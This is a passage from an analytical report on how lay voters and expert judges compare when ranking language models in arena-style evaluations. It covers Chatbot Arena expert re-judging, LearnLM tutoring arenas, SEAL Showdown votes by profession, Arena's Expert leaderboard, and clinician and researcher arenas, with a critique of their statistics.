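Agreement on individual battles is much less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents. A voter who always picked it would have matched the experts in 82.5% to 89.4% of battles, provided that few were ties. In both pairings, users matched each expert less often than that voter would have. If nobody called a tie, Cohen's kappa between users and experts ranges from −0.07 to 0.42, and between the two experts it is 0.51 in the Llama battles and 0.16 in the GPT-3.5 battles. Kappa tends to be low when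 most verdicts favor one side, and the experts preferred the weaker model in only 17 to 28 of 160 battles, so a few different votes would change it. Even so, the check provides good evidence that users and experts both considered GPT-4-Turbo the better model, but only weak evidence that they agreed on which battles it lost.

Some of these battles probably had no correct winner. LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no single correct answer, and gave two examples. In the first, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the life cycle of plants. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama-2-13B gave the same option with an explanation. A student rushing through homework might prefer the short answer, while one revising for an exam might prefer the explanation. In the second, a user asked what a "product mindset" means for startup founders,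 and both models produced reasonable lists.

In early 2024 the check answered a serious doubt about Chatbot Arena, that unpaid, anonymous votes might be little better than noise. People who read carefully and looked things up ranked the models in the same order as the crowd. These experts differed from the users in the care they took, but nobody had chosen them for their knowledge of the subjects. The subjects were also very mixed. When LMSYS sorted the arena's prompts into 600 topics, the largest held about 1% of them, so a random 160 battles would include only one or two from even the most popular topic. A search engine helps a reader catch a wrong date, but it is less help in noticing that a treatment plan has ignored something the patient mentioned in passing, which is the sort of error a clinician would be there to catch. LMSYS warned that its data might not reflect specialised domains,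 and that it had studied the models' helpfulness but not their safety.

The check also provides little evidence about closely matched models. The models in each of its two pairings were more than 200 points apart by the users' votes, whereas only 35 points separate first and fifteenth place on the text leaderboard. When the gap is that small, the order depends on battles that either model could win, and LMSYS's users and experts agreed least on those battles. Llama-2-13B also made mistakes that a search engine would reveal, and current models' errors are presumably harder to find.

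### A task that needs no professional knowledge

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, ran nearly the same check on a task where professional knowledge should make no difference. In their BioMotion Arena, language models write code that animates a moving person as a set of dots, usually 15, at the joints and a few other points on the body. Voters pick the better animation. People can recognise a walking figure in such dots from infancy. The team recruited 53 participants, who cast more than 45,000 votes on 53 models.

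Two experts then re-judged 150 battles in which OpenAI's o3 met either Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They agreed with the original voters in 84.3% to 88.7% of battles, depending on the expert and the pairing, and with each other in 94.9% of battles for one pairing and 96.2% for the other. These models were closer in strength than LMSYS's. o3 won 62% of the users' votes against Qwen3-32B and 67% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a general impression that o3 was better would not have produced such high agreement. Assuming no ties, kappa between voters and experts was 0.67 to 0.74. Voters and experts never differed by more than three percentage points on o3's share of wins.

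The experts here were researchers who work on language models, and that work gives them no particular advantage in judging whether a figure walks naturally. Yet they agreed with each other 8 to 11 points more often than with the voters, a gap at least as large as the average one in LMSYS's check. The two researchers may have judged more carefully than the voters, or they may have shared viewing habits. So if clinicians agree with one another ten points more often than with lay voters, that gap alone does not show that medical knowledge caused it.

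The agreement may be high partly because some battles were easy to judge. Many models could not produce a human figure, and a recognisable walk is clearly better than a jumble of dots. Voters rejected both animations in 79% of the battles over basic movements between models specialised for coding. Chen, Deng and colleagues suspect that the few disagreements between experts came from battles where both animations were very poor or the code failed to run properly.

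### Teachers as students and as reviewers

Google's LearnLM team, which adapts the company's models for education, ran a test that varied the judges' role but not their profession. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) describes the arena, held in May 2025 with five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, and ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then used in the ChatGPT app.

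In the first stage, 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios. Each scenario specified a subject, a learning goal, an opening message, the student's personality and instructions for the tutor. The educator held a full conversation with each of two models in turn, without knowing which was which. Separate conversations let each model steer the lesson, as a good tutor does, whereas both models in a Chatbot Arena battle receive the same messages at every turn. The educators completed 1,333 match-ups (2,666 conversations) and reported in which conversation of each pair they could better achieve their learning goal.

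In the second stage, 206 educators and pedagogy experts read the transcripts, again without seeing the models' names. They made 4,306 assessments, about three for each match-up. A reviewer first rated each conversation on a 25-item rubric, then compared the two on questions such as which tutor had better helped the student achieve the learning goal.

The educators who had played students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o joint first on achieving the learning goal. Reviewers of the same conversations ranked Gemini alone in first place. The reviewers also judged which model tutored better. Excluding ties, they chose Gemini over ChatGPT-4o in 61.0% of comparisons, over Claude in 71.3%, over o3 in 74.2% and over GPT-4o in 81.8%.

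Google explains this by saying that students often like help that does not teach them much. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a poor tutor. Both groups were educators, so a lack of professional knowledge cannot explain why the role-players thought as highly of ChatGPT-4o as of Gemini. If Google is right, professionals judge differently when they are judging for themselves than when they are judging for somebody else. That would matter for any arena where professionals ask their own questions, because a doctor who wants a quick answer on a busy ward may vote more like a student who wants easy help than like an examiner.

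The two groups also answered different questions. Role-players reported on their success at a goal that the scenario had assigned, while reviewers judged how well the tutor had helped a student. In one scenario from the team's earlier report, *LearnLM* (2024), a beginner at Python wants a quick fix for some faulty code without doing much work, but the teacher has told the tutor not to give the solution away. If the tutor hands over the corrected code anyway, the student gets what they wanted against the teacher's instructions, so two judges could agree about what happened and still give different verdicts.

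Another possible cause is the rubric. Just before choosing, reviewers had rated each tutor on whether it asked questions, promoted active engagement and avoided giving away answers too quickly. Many of them then praised Gemini for these same qualities. A rubric can legitimately remind experts what good teaching involves, but the role-players had no such reminder. Reviewers who read the transcripts without the rubric might have judged ChatGPT-4o more favourably.

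Reviewers reading a transcript also miss part of the role-players' experience, such as how long they waited for replies. Several role-players complained that Gemini was slow. One reported a ten-minute wait, and at least one preferred ChatGPT-4o because Gemini was slow. Google ran Gemini on experimental infrastructure and the other models through their makers' public services, where it noticed no delays. The test setup may therefore explain part of Gemini's weaker result with the role-players.

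Chance could also account for some of the difference. With 1,333 match-ups spread over ten pairings of five models, the gap between two models has a margin of error of about ±37 rating points, before allowing for ties or for educators who took part several times. The role-players' tie is therefore compatible with a modest lead for Gemini. The reviewers' 61.0% preference for Gemini over ChatGPT-4o corresponds to a lead of about 78 points, which would be hard to reconcile with a tie, but that figure comes from the question about better tutoring. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* shows the learning-goal ratings only in a chart and doesn't report how often role-players and reviewers agreed on individual match-ups.

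The earlier test makes it less likely that chance or wording fully explains the difference between role-players and reviewers. *LearnLM* compared a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained for tutoring with the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The design was much the same, with 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments. Reviewers preferred the LearnLM model to all three rivals. Role-players preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and the other two. According to an appendix, role-players and reviewers both answered the question "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" If so, the wording cannot have caused the difference. However, that question is missing from the role-players' questionnaire as printed elsewhere in the report. The reviewers in this test also completed a long rubric before choosing, so the test does not rule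 out the rubric's influence.

The role-players in the 2024 test still thought like teachers. The team analysed 203 of their written explanations. Those who preferred the LearnLM model mentioned whether the tutor gave away answers in 34% of their explanations, compared with 19% for those who preferred a rival. Those who chose a rival were slightly more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation. Some found LearnLM patronising, or too reluctant to help a student who was clearly stuck.

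In a smaller trial in the same report, the two groups differed in qualifications as well as role. Eighteen medical students held 290 conversations with the LearnLM model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physicians who teach medicine reviewed them. The physicians consistently preferred LearnLM. The students had no decisive preference, but their averages also favoured LearnLM on every question. Their preference was strongest on which tutor was more enjoyable, at 9.9% on the team's scale, while the physicians' preference on which tutor taught better was 6.1%. The students' averages were less certain because they gave one verdict on each pair of conversations, compared with about three from the physicians, so the two groups may have held much the same view.

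Google had a commercial interest in these results. It developed the rubric, with advice from outside specialists, and based the scenarios partly on uses identified by its own product team. It had also built LearnLM's training in teaching methods into the Gemini models. These choices are a reason to doubt the size of Gemini's lead among the reviewers, but a weaker reason to doubt that the two groups differed, since Google gained nothing by reporting that educators who had used the tutors rated a competitor's as highly as its own. An independent team could test the competing explanations by asking some role-players to review their own transcripts a few weeks later, and by withholding the rubric from half of the reviewers.

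### Lay readers and professional writers

Before chat arenas existed, machine translation researchers had found that professionals and crowd workers judged systems differently. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021), professional translators assessed the output of leading translation systems that crowd workers had already ranked. The translators put the systems in a substantially different order and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Unlike the crowd workers, they marked individual errors with the whole document in view, so method and expertise changed together, as they did in Google's second stage.

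In a more recent study of creative writing, the two groups answered the same questions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 verdicts on pairs of passages, one by a trained human writer and one by a language model. The judges were 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds of choosing the AI passage for quality of writing were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. General readers tended to choose the AI passage, with odds of 1.82 in its favour.

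General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers), but on average they preferred the AI passages. The 95% interval for their odds of doing so was 1.53 to 2.15, where 1 would mean an even split. An arena open to everyone would therefore have ranked these writers in the opposite order to an arena of trained readers, and with high statistical confidence.

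*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports results from what may be the same comparisons, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It takes the majority verdict on each pair. With prompted models, experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of cases and lay judges in 44.0%. The researchers then fine-tuned models by training them further on the books of particular authors. The experts' preference for human writing fell by 44.9 points, to about 38%, and the lay judges' fell by 12.9 points, to about 31%. The gap between the groups shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7 on quality, and disappeared on how well a passage matched the author's style.

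The paper suggests this happened because fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornate language that experts had recognised as signs of AI writing. If so, the lay judges had either missed these faults or not minded them, and the two groups agreed more once the faults were gone. The rate of agreement between lay people and experts therefore depends on the models being compared as well as on the judges. A rate measured in 2024 may be too low for models that no longer make the errors only experts noticed, or too high if newer models write so fluently that lay readers overlook the errors that remain.

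*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) grouped readers by which features of a text predicted their choices. One group, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to how rich and accessible the language was, judged by measures such as sentence complexity, readability and variety of vocabulary. The paper also lists earlier studies whose results seem to contradict each other. Average readers preferred AI texts even to those of canonical authors, while literary experts preferred human texts. Those studies used different texts and writers, so both groups would need to read the same passages to show how much of the conflict comes from the readers.

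These comparisons are between a human and a model. Lay and expert readers may agree more about the differences between two models. In Jha's study, for example, crowdworkers and experts ranked six models in the same order.

### Patients, therapists and physicians

In one mental health study, therapists and members of the public both generally rated language models' answers above those written by therapists. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from a public counselling site and paired an answer that a licensed therapist had posted there with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists who judged the answers did not know that some came from language models. They scored each answer from one to five on qualities such as clarity, support and respect. The therapists also rated the models'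 answers higher for professional acceptability.

The two groups agreed when comparing models with humans, but this is little evidence of whether they would rank the models alike. After adjusting for their backgrounds, members of the public rated Gemini's answers lower than ChatGPT's. Wang and colleagues had too few therapists to run the same comparison. The 23 therapists judged three questions each, for a total of 69 pairs, fewer than one for each of the 90 questions. Their preference was also statistically weaker than the public's.

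The two groups' agreement may reflect shared taste more than shared judgement of what would help. The models' answers were longer and more positive in tone than the therapists', and both groups may have responded to that. Wang and colleagues caution that an answer people rate poorly could still do more good than one they rate highly. The therapists' other replies suggest that they distinguished a good answer from a suitable source of help, so a professional's arena vote for a model's answer does not imply approval of the model for professional use. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model to patients for general information about mental health, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy.

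Lay people and experts can also read the same reply in opposite ways. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) asked experts and crowdworkers to label replies to people who were describing their troubles. For 48% of the replies that the typical expert found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the speaker was validating the other person's feelings or showing understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way about any of these replies. The 48% overstates how often a single lay voter would make this mistake, because a reply counted if just one crowdworker made it, which becomes more likely as more people are asked. But the contrast with the experts suggests that sympathetic wording can convince some lay readers that a reply is empathic when experts find it dismissive.

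*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how ten lay people and five physicians rated the same answers to medical questions. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, lay people tended to place more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate. If both patterns held in a larger sample, patients would favour Gemini's more accurate answers but might vote against ChatGPT's. The sample is too small to rely on. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training. The lay raters were about 25 on average, mostly students or graduates living in Europe, and may not have much in common with the patients a hospital would want to represent.

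## Ratings split by the voter's profession and the kind of question

Having experts re-judge battles is slow. A platform that already holds many votes can instead split them by the voter's profession or by the kind of question and compute separate ratings for each group. If clinicians' votes rank the models differently from everyone else's, a hospital should not rely on the overall leaderboard.

### How pooling hides a minority of experts

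Suppose 90% of voters have no training in a field and prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, while the other 10% are experts and prefer B in 70%. A's share of all votes is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 57%, which puts it about 49 rating points ahead. The experts' votes alone would put B about 147 points ahead. More votes from the same mix of voters would not change this, and A would keep its lead until experts made up a third of the voters.

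The size of the minority depends on the field. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat app that gives its contributors free access to many companies' models. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that healthcare professionals wrote 11.02% of the health questions on the app, legal professionals wrote 3.73% of the legal questions, and software and IT professionals wrote 30.4% of the technology questions. The table shows what a pooled rating would look like if professionals voted in these proportions and disagreed with everyone else as in the example.

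| Experts' share of votes | A's share of all votes | Pooled rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.73% (legal questions) | 58.9% | A ahead by 62 |
| 11.02% (health questions) | 56.7% | A ahead by 47 |
| 30.4% (technology questions) | 50.9% | A ahead by 6 |
| 100% | 30.0% | B ahead by 147 |

Without any expert votes, A would lead by 70 points. The lawyers strongly prefer B, but their votes reduce that lead by only 8 points, so a reader of the leaderboard would have no reason to suspect that the lawyers disagreed.

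### Votes split by profession

Scale uses the same app for an arena called SEAL Showdown. The app occasionally offers users an optional battle between the model they are chatting with and a rival, with both names hidden. The voters are younger and better educated than the general public, with a median age of 31 and a college degree in 88.6% of cases, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Comparing lawyers with the other voters on Showdown therefore mostly means comparing them with other graduates, and the gap between lawyers and the public could be larger.

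Gu (2025) wrote in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that Scale could verify each contributor's profession. For the 2026 analysis, Gu and colleagues took the most recent job title from each voter's résumé and had a language model assign it to one of 12 professions. This provides more information than Arena has about its voters, but it is a weaker check than the medical licence verification that some arenas for professionals require. The categories are also broad, so "Healthcare & Medicine" could include a hospital records manager as well as a surgeon.

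Gu and colleagues ran a likelihood-ratio test on 108,176 battles to find out whether voters' professions affected their votes. The test compares two statistical models of the same votes. The simpler model ignores profession, while the other lets preferences differ between professions. Both adjust for style, such as answer length. The second model always fits at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust, so the test assesses whether it fits better by more than chance would produce.

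The test statistic, LR, is twice the improvement in fit from the first statistical model to the second, measured by the logarithm of the probability that each gives to the recorded votes. The second model had 209 extra adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom (df). That is how many it would take to give eleven more professions their own ratings of 20 language models, with one rating per profession fixed as a reference (11 × 19). If profession made no difference, LR would average 209 and exceed about 244 only one time in twenty. Gu and colleagues obtained 392.62, and 304.65 when they also controlled for the topic of the question. Both values are well beyond what chance would explain.

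Those thresholds assume independent votes, but one person's votes usually resemble each other. If this resemblance inflated LR by a quarter, the result after controlling for topic would be borderline. A few heavy voters are unlikely to have produced the result, since people with fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95.3% of all battles when Scale AI published its technical report.

With 108,176 battles, even a small difference between professions can be statistically significant. Gu and colleagues do not state an effect size, but their figures allow a rough estimate. LR exceeded its chance average by about 184. For evenly matched models, that excess is roughly a quarter of the number of battles times the average squared shift in the log-odds of winning. The typical shift is then 0.08, or about 14 rating points, which changes a win rate by two percentage points. After controlling for topic,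 the typical shift is about 10 rating points. Ties would change these estimates somewhat.

A shift of 14 points would be enough to reorder neighbours near the top of Arena's text leaderboard, but it would rarely make a weak model look strong. However, an average over all professions, like a pooled rating, can hide a large difference in one of them. If one profession with 3% of the votes caused the whole effect, its rating gaps would typically differ from everyone else's by about 80 points. The test cannot distinguish that case from twelve professions that each differ slightly.

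A difference in ratings between professions also does not show that expertise caused it. A nurse's vote on a holiday itinerary counts as a healthcare vote, so accountants and designers could be disagreeing on questions that neither knows much about. The difference may also come from the voters' continent, language or age. According to Gu, Showdown's rankings varied with all three, and some professions probably have younger or more international members than others.

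Gu and colleagues come closest to measuring expertise when they compare software engineers with all other voters across 32,535 coding battles. Engineers gave higher ratings to all four versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 on the leaderboard: Sonnet and Haiku, each with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. Gu and colleagues call the difference "a huge bump" and chart it, but don't state its size in the text. Sonnet 4.5 was already in the leading group of the pooled ranking over all topics, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a post about newly added models, so engineers may have widened a lead that other voters had already given it.

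The ratings for these four models are also less precise than one might expect from a total of 32,535 votes. Each group's votes give a rating gap between any two models. If engineers cast 10,000 of the votes, spread evenly over 20 models, the difference between the two groups' gaps would have a margin of error of about ±36 points. The margin would be wider for the Claude 4.5 models because they had less time to collect votes. Sonnet came out at the end of September 2025 and Haiku in mid-October, and the data stop on 30 November. A shift in the same direction by four models is better evidence than a shift by one, although all four come from one developer and probably write in similar ways.

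The way Showdown creates battles could also contribute, because one of the two answers always comes from the model the voter was already using. Engineers who choose Claude for the tasks it handles well would produce many battles on those tasks. Scale's rating model includes a term for any general advantage of the model already in use, but the term would not remove an advantage on particular kinds of question.

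### Professionals ask harder questions

When a platform splits votes by profession, the questions change along with the voters. Scale had a language model rate the difficulty of each question, and it rated 61.2% of medical professionals' questions in their own field as highly difficult, and 50.7% of legal professionals'. Both groups asked a much larger share of highly difficult questions than people outside their field did, though the gap was smaller in software. "High" difficulty means that answering takes an advanced degree, so the model may partly be responding to professional vocabulary. A doctor and a patient could ask about the same drug interaction in different words and have their questions rated differently.

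Professionals also ask about different subjects than other users do. On Scale's app, healthcare professionals wrote about 24% of the questions on surgery and on treating severe psychiatric disorders, but only 2.5% of those on sleep and fatigue. Legal professionals wrote 16.6% of the requests for pleadings, motions and briefs, but only 1.5% of the questions on visas and citizenship. Software and IT professionals wrote half the questions about running large-scale computing infrastructure, but only 22% of those about spreadsheets.

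A different mix of questions can reverse a ranking even if professionals and lay voters judge every answer the same way. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B on easy questions and 35% on hard ones, whoever is voting. If 60% of professionals' questions are hard, A wins 45% of their battles and trails by 35 Elo points. If only 15% of lay voters' questions are hard, A wins 56% of theirs and leads by 44 points.

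Showdown's data contain an effect of this kind. Scale AI found that versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult questions, but had little advantage on easier ones. A profession that asks harder questions would therefore tend to favour models with extended thinking, whether or not its members are better judges. Controlling for topic only partly solves the problem, because Scale's topics are as broad as "Health & Medical Professions", which would cover both a surgical plan and a question about tiredness. This control still removed about half of the excess in LR, and finer topics and a control for difficulty might remove more.

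A hospital choosing a model needs the one its own clinicians judge best on their own questions, so it hardly matters to the hospital whether the difference comes from the questions or the judges. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to use public votes instead. If professionals differ mainly in what they ask, a platform could get roughly the right ranking by selecting questions like theirs from its public data. That would not help if professionals notice errors that other voters miss, because those voters would still be judging the answers.

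### Arena's Expert and occupational leaderboards

Arena selects questions this way for its Expert leaderboard. According to Arena's changelog, it launched eight occupational leaderboards on the same day, 5 November 2025, including "Medicine and Healthcare", "Legal and Government" and "Business, Management, and Financial Operations".

LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes how two language models sort the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 classifies each prompt, without the answers, by whether it shows expert reasoning or knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to any number of 23 occupational fields, adapted from the US government's classification of jobs. The eight leaderboards cover the largest fields, and each applies the usual rating method to the votes on prompts tagged with its field.

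Arena does not check its voters' expertise, although its help page says that "expert contributors" create the prompts, and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* says they come from "expert users". One prompt tagged as expert asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria exist, which an economist or a student might ask. A request to explain in depth, with sources, how to enforce an adjudication order in India did not get the tag, though a practising lawyer could well have written it.

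On Arena the person who writes a prompt also votes, so selecting expert-looking prompts should raise the share of experts among the voters. Judging by Scale's figures, experts may still be a minority. Healthcare professionals wrote 11.02% of the health questions on Scale's app, and 61.2% of those were of "high" difficulty. If more than 8% of everyone else's health questions were also that difficult, professionals wrote less than half of the difficult ones. In law the threshold is 2%. Arena's expert tag is stricter than Scale's "high" difficulty, and the two platforms have different users, so the share of professionals on the Expert leaderboard could be higher or lower than this comparison implies.

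The selection changes the ratings. LMArena compared the top 30 models on samples with equal numbers of votes, because smaller samples spread ratings out by chance. The scores spanned 84 points on expert prompts, 66 on the larger "hard" category and 56 overall. LMArena takes the wider spread to mean that expert prompts reveal finer differences between models. That is plausible, but a bias shared by voters also widens rating gaps, so the spread alone does not show that the voters were right.

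By December 2025, some models scored very differently on expert prompts than in the general ranking. LMArena compared the two scores for 139 models, with style control applied to both. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking gained the most, rising 85 points from 1460 in the general ranking to 1545 on expert prompts. xAI's Grok 4.1 fell 25 points, from 1465 to 1440. Opus 4.5's expected win rate against Grok 4.1 was 49% based on the general scores and 65% based on the expert scores.

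Models with extended thinking gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost a median of 9. That fits Scale's finding that thinking helps on harder questions. But Opus 4.5 gained more without thinking (85 points) than with it (about 52). These models are now a year old, so the size of the shifts is more useful to a buyer than the order of the models.

Claude 4.5 models also did better among Scale's software engineers than among other voters on coding questions. Several of them also gained on Arena's expert prompts, which the platform selects without checking who is voting. Some of the engineers' preference may therefore come from the questions they ask. The comparison is loose because Arena's expert prompts cover many fields and probably come from more knowledgeable voters. Gu and colleagues could test this more directly by comparing engineers with other voters on coding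 questions of equal difficulty.

The Expert leaderboard may be a poor guide to how well models do legal or medical work. Software and IT is the largest field among expert prompts, followed by mathematics and then the sciences, so a model could gain many points by writing better code and proofs without getting better at legal drafting.

The occupational leaderboards, by contrast, match the subject but include easy questions and votes from anyone. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored well in "Medicine and Healthcare". Yet GPT-4o lost more points than any other model when LMArena moved from hard prompts to expert ones. One possible explanation is that most medical prompts on Arena, like most health questions on Scale's app, come from people asking about their own health. GPT-4o's answers may have suited them better than people with technical questions. Ranking models on expert medical prompts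 alone would help to test this. However, that ranking would have far fewer votes, and Arena's first Expert ratings, which covered all fields, already had margins of error of 12 to 36 points for the top 30 models.

How a platform weighs the fields can also mislead a buyer. When LMArena recalculated its ratings so that the eight largest occupational fields counted equally, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450, and the next three models were within ten points. On the Expert leaderboard, which selects difficult questions, Gemini was fourth behind three versions of Claude, although its confidence interval overlapped with all of theirs. Both methods are reasonable ways to represent professional work.

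### Voters who write in different languages

A voter's language may also affect the ranking, and its effect can be mistaken for that of profession. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, published in May 2026, used 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The researchers grouped the votes by language, language family, type of task, and combinations of language and task. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking to every group with at least 50 votes, which produced 388 rankings besides the global one.

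Rankings for a single language or language family predicted that group's votes much better than the global ranking did, but rankings for a type of task, such as coding or questions that need domain knowledge, were hardly better than the global one. The top five models in the global ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for language families. Grok 4, one of those five, came last of the 52 models among voters writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

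The researchers then looked for the smallest set of rankings that would fit nearly all the votes. They counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the actual winner a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. When the required probability was 65%, the method picked rankings based on Thai prompts, Dutch prompts about creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic coding and Romanian prompts needing domain knowledge.

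The paper's five "preference clusters" may reflect chance rather than five kinds of voter. A battle has two possible winners, so a ranking with very large gaps between models will fit about half of all votes by luck. Five unrelated rankings of that kind would cover 1 − (½)⁵ = 97% of votes, about as many as the five in the paper. Small groups tend to produce such gaps. With 50 votes spread over 52 models, the average model has about two battles, and a model that wins both gets an extreme rating. The paper's other results also fit this explanation. Seven rankings were enough to cover 95% of votes even when the required probability was 95%, which is far more certainty than individual Arena votes normally allow.

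The paper's evidence on how much voters disagree has a similar problem. It reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter chose the opposite winner for the same two models, though its abstract says nearly two-thirds. That could happen even if everyone had the same tastes but voted a little erratically. If the better model wins 64 of 100 battles, the other model's 36 wins cancel 36 of those 64, so 72 votes cancel out. The paper also gives the higher-rated model a 53% chance of winning at a 50-point rating gap, but on the standard Elo scale it is 57%.

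There may still be a real difference between languages. Random groups of votes produced smaller rating gaps than language groups did, which supports a real difference if the random groups were as small as the language groups. Gu's report that Gemini did better among non-English users of Showdown, a separate platform, than among its English-speaking users also gives some support. However, the researchers scored the rankings on the same votes they had fitted them to, which favours small groups. A more convincing test would fit each language's ranking to part of its votes and predict the rest.

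The weak results for task rankings are compatible with Arena's findings about expert prompts. Even the 105-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 implies that Grok would win about a third of their battles, so a ranking can be useful for choosing a model while predicting single votes poorly. The task categories are also much broader than Arena's expert tag. Comparisons between professions should, however, be made among voters who write in the same language. If most of a platform's lawyers write in English and many of its other voters don't, a difference between their rankings could come from how well the models handle other languages rather than from legal knowledge.

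### BiomedArena

A platform can set up a separate arena for a field and invite people who work in it, instead of dividing up general votes. BiomedArena, a partnership between LMArena and the company DataTecnica, does this for biomedical research. It builds on CARDBiomedBench, a set of biomedical questions that DataTecnica developed with a centre for Alzheimer's research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The arena's tasks include interpreting experimental data, reviewing the literature and proposing hypotheses, and general arenas probably receive few such requests.

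Scientists at the NIH already use the platform, so at least some of its voters are experts. But LMArena's announcement describes no check of voters' qualifications, and it presents the project as open and community-driven. The ratings could therefore combine votes from NIH scientists, students and enthusiasts, and unless the platform records who is voting, readers could not tell how much the scientists influenced the result. Biomedical researchers are also not necessarily clinicians, and a geneticist who is good at judging a proposed experiment may have no experience of choosing a treatment for a patient.

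## Arenas in which only professionals vote

Four other arenas choose their voters more carefully than BiomedArena does. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for clinicians. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers compared answers to questions about the scientific literature. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals for new research, and *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared literature reviews.

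| | MedArena | SciArena | Ideation Arena | LitReview Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 357 clinicians | 102 recruited researchers, plus the public | 105 computer science researchers | 105 researchers who have written AI papers |
| Check on voters | US licence; none that works abroad | Publications for recruits; none for the public | Research experience and self-reported fields | Questionnaire on fields and publications |
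| Who sets the questions | The voters | The voters | The organisers | The organisers |
| Votes | 1,571 | 20,832 | Over 6,000 | About 3,000 |
| Competitors | 12 models | 47 models | 24 models and agents | 9 models and agents, plus human drafts |
| Expert-expert agreement | Not reported | 82% | 56.8% | 86.1% |

### Who votes, and on whose questions

MedArena has the strictest check. Clinicians sign in through Doximity, a professional network that confirms they hold a US licence, or enter the identification number that the US government gives healthcare providers. Clinicians outside the US must submit credentials, but MedArena does not verify these. Of the users who stated their qualification, 84% were doctors and the rest were mostly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Nearly two-thirds had been licensed for at least five years.

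These clinicians ask their own questions, such as which antipsychotic to give a delirious patient with an abnormal heart rhythm, or how to appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug. About a third of the questions ask for medical facts and another third concern treatment. Letting clinicians ask their own questions makes the votes realistic, but a licensed clinician is not an expert on every question they ask. A general practitioner who asks whether surgeons routinely place stents in the brain after a stroke may not know the answer, and so may miss an error that a neurologist would catch. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive wrong answer could win.

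Many clinicians also voted quickly. The median vote took 55 seconds and the average 2.5 minutes, while Wu and colleagues say lay users typically spend a few seconds. But two typical answers on MedArena total about 8,000 characters, or about 1,300 words, which would take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Only about one vote in ten took that long. Most clinicians must have skimmed, unless they did much of their reading while the answers were still appearing on the screen. The graduate students who checked Chatbot Arena's votes spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up the facts.

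The 102 voters SciArena recruited were all PhD or other graduate students. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training before voting. Engineering was the largest group, with 42 voters, including 15 computer scientists. Sixteen worked in healthcare, but only three in clinical medicine, so SciArena's "Healthcare" ratings mostly reflect the views of graduate students in fields such as pharmacy and public health.

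SciArena is no longer strictly an arena for professionals, because anyone can now vote on it. It discards votes from users whose voting pattern looks abnormal compared with earlier votes on the same pairings. This should catch bots and vandals, but it would still admit a lay voter who tends to side with the majority, and it might exclude a specialist with unusual standards.

For each question, SciArena also retrieves up to 30 passages from scientific papers and gives the same ones to both models, which each write an answer with citations. It then removes formatting such as bold text from the answers. A win therefore shows that a model made better use of those passages, but gives little evidence of how well it would find papers by itself.

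Ideation Arena and LitReview Arena set their own questions. Ideation Arena takes a published computer science paper, gives every system the titles and abstracts of the works the paper cites, and asks for a new research proposal. Voters choose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in. LitReview Arena takes its topics from highly cited surveys of AI research and asks for a literature review on each. Because the organisers set the questions, they can match them to voters who know the subject, which an arena cannot do when people bring their own questions.

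Ideation Arena's matching was fairly loose because it relied on the fields voters claimed for themselves. The 105 researchers each claimed almost five of the eight broad areas on average, and 89 claimed natural language processing. LitReview Arena asked its voters for more evidence, including their publications and at least five papers they knew well.

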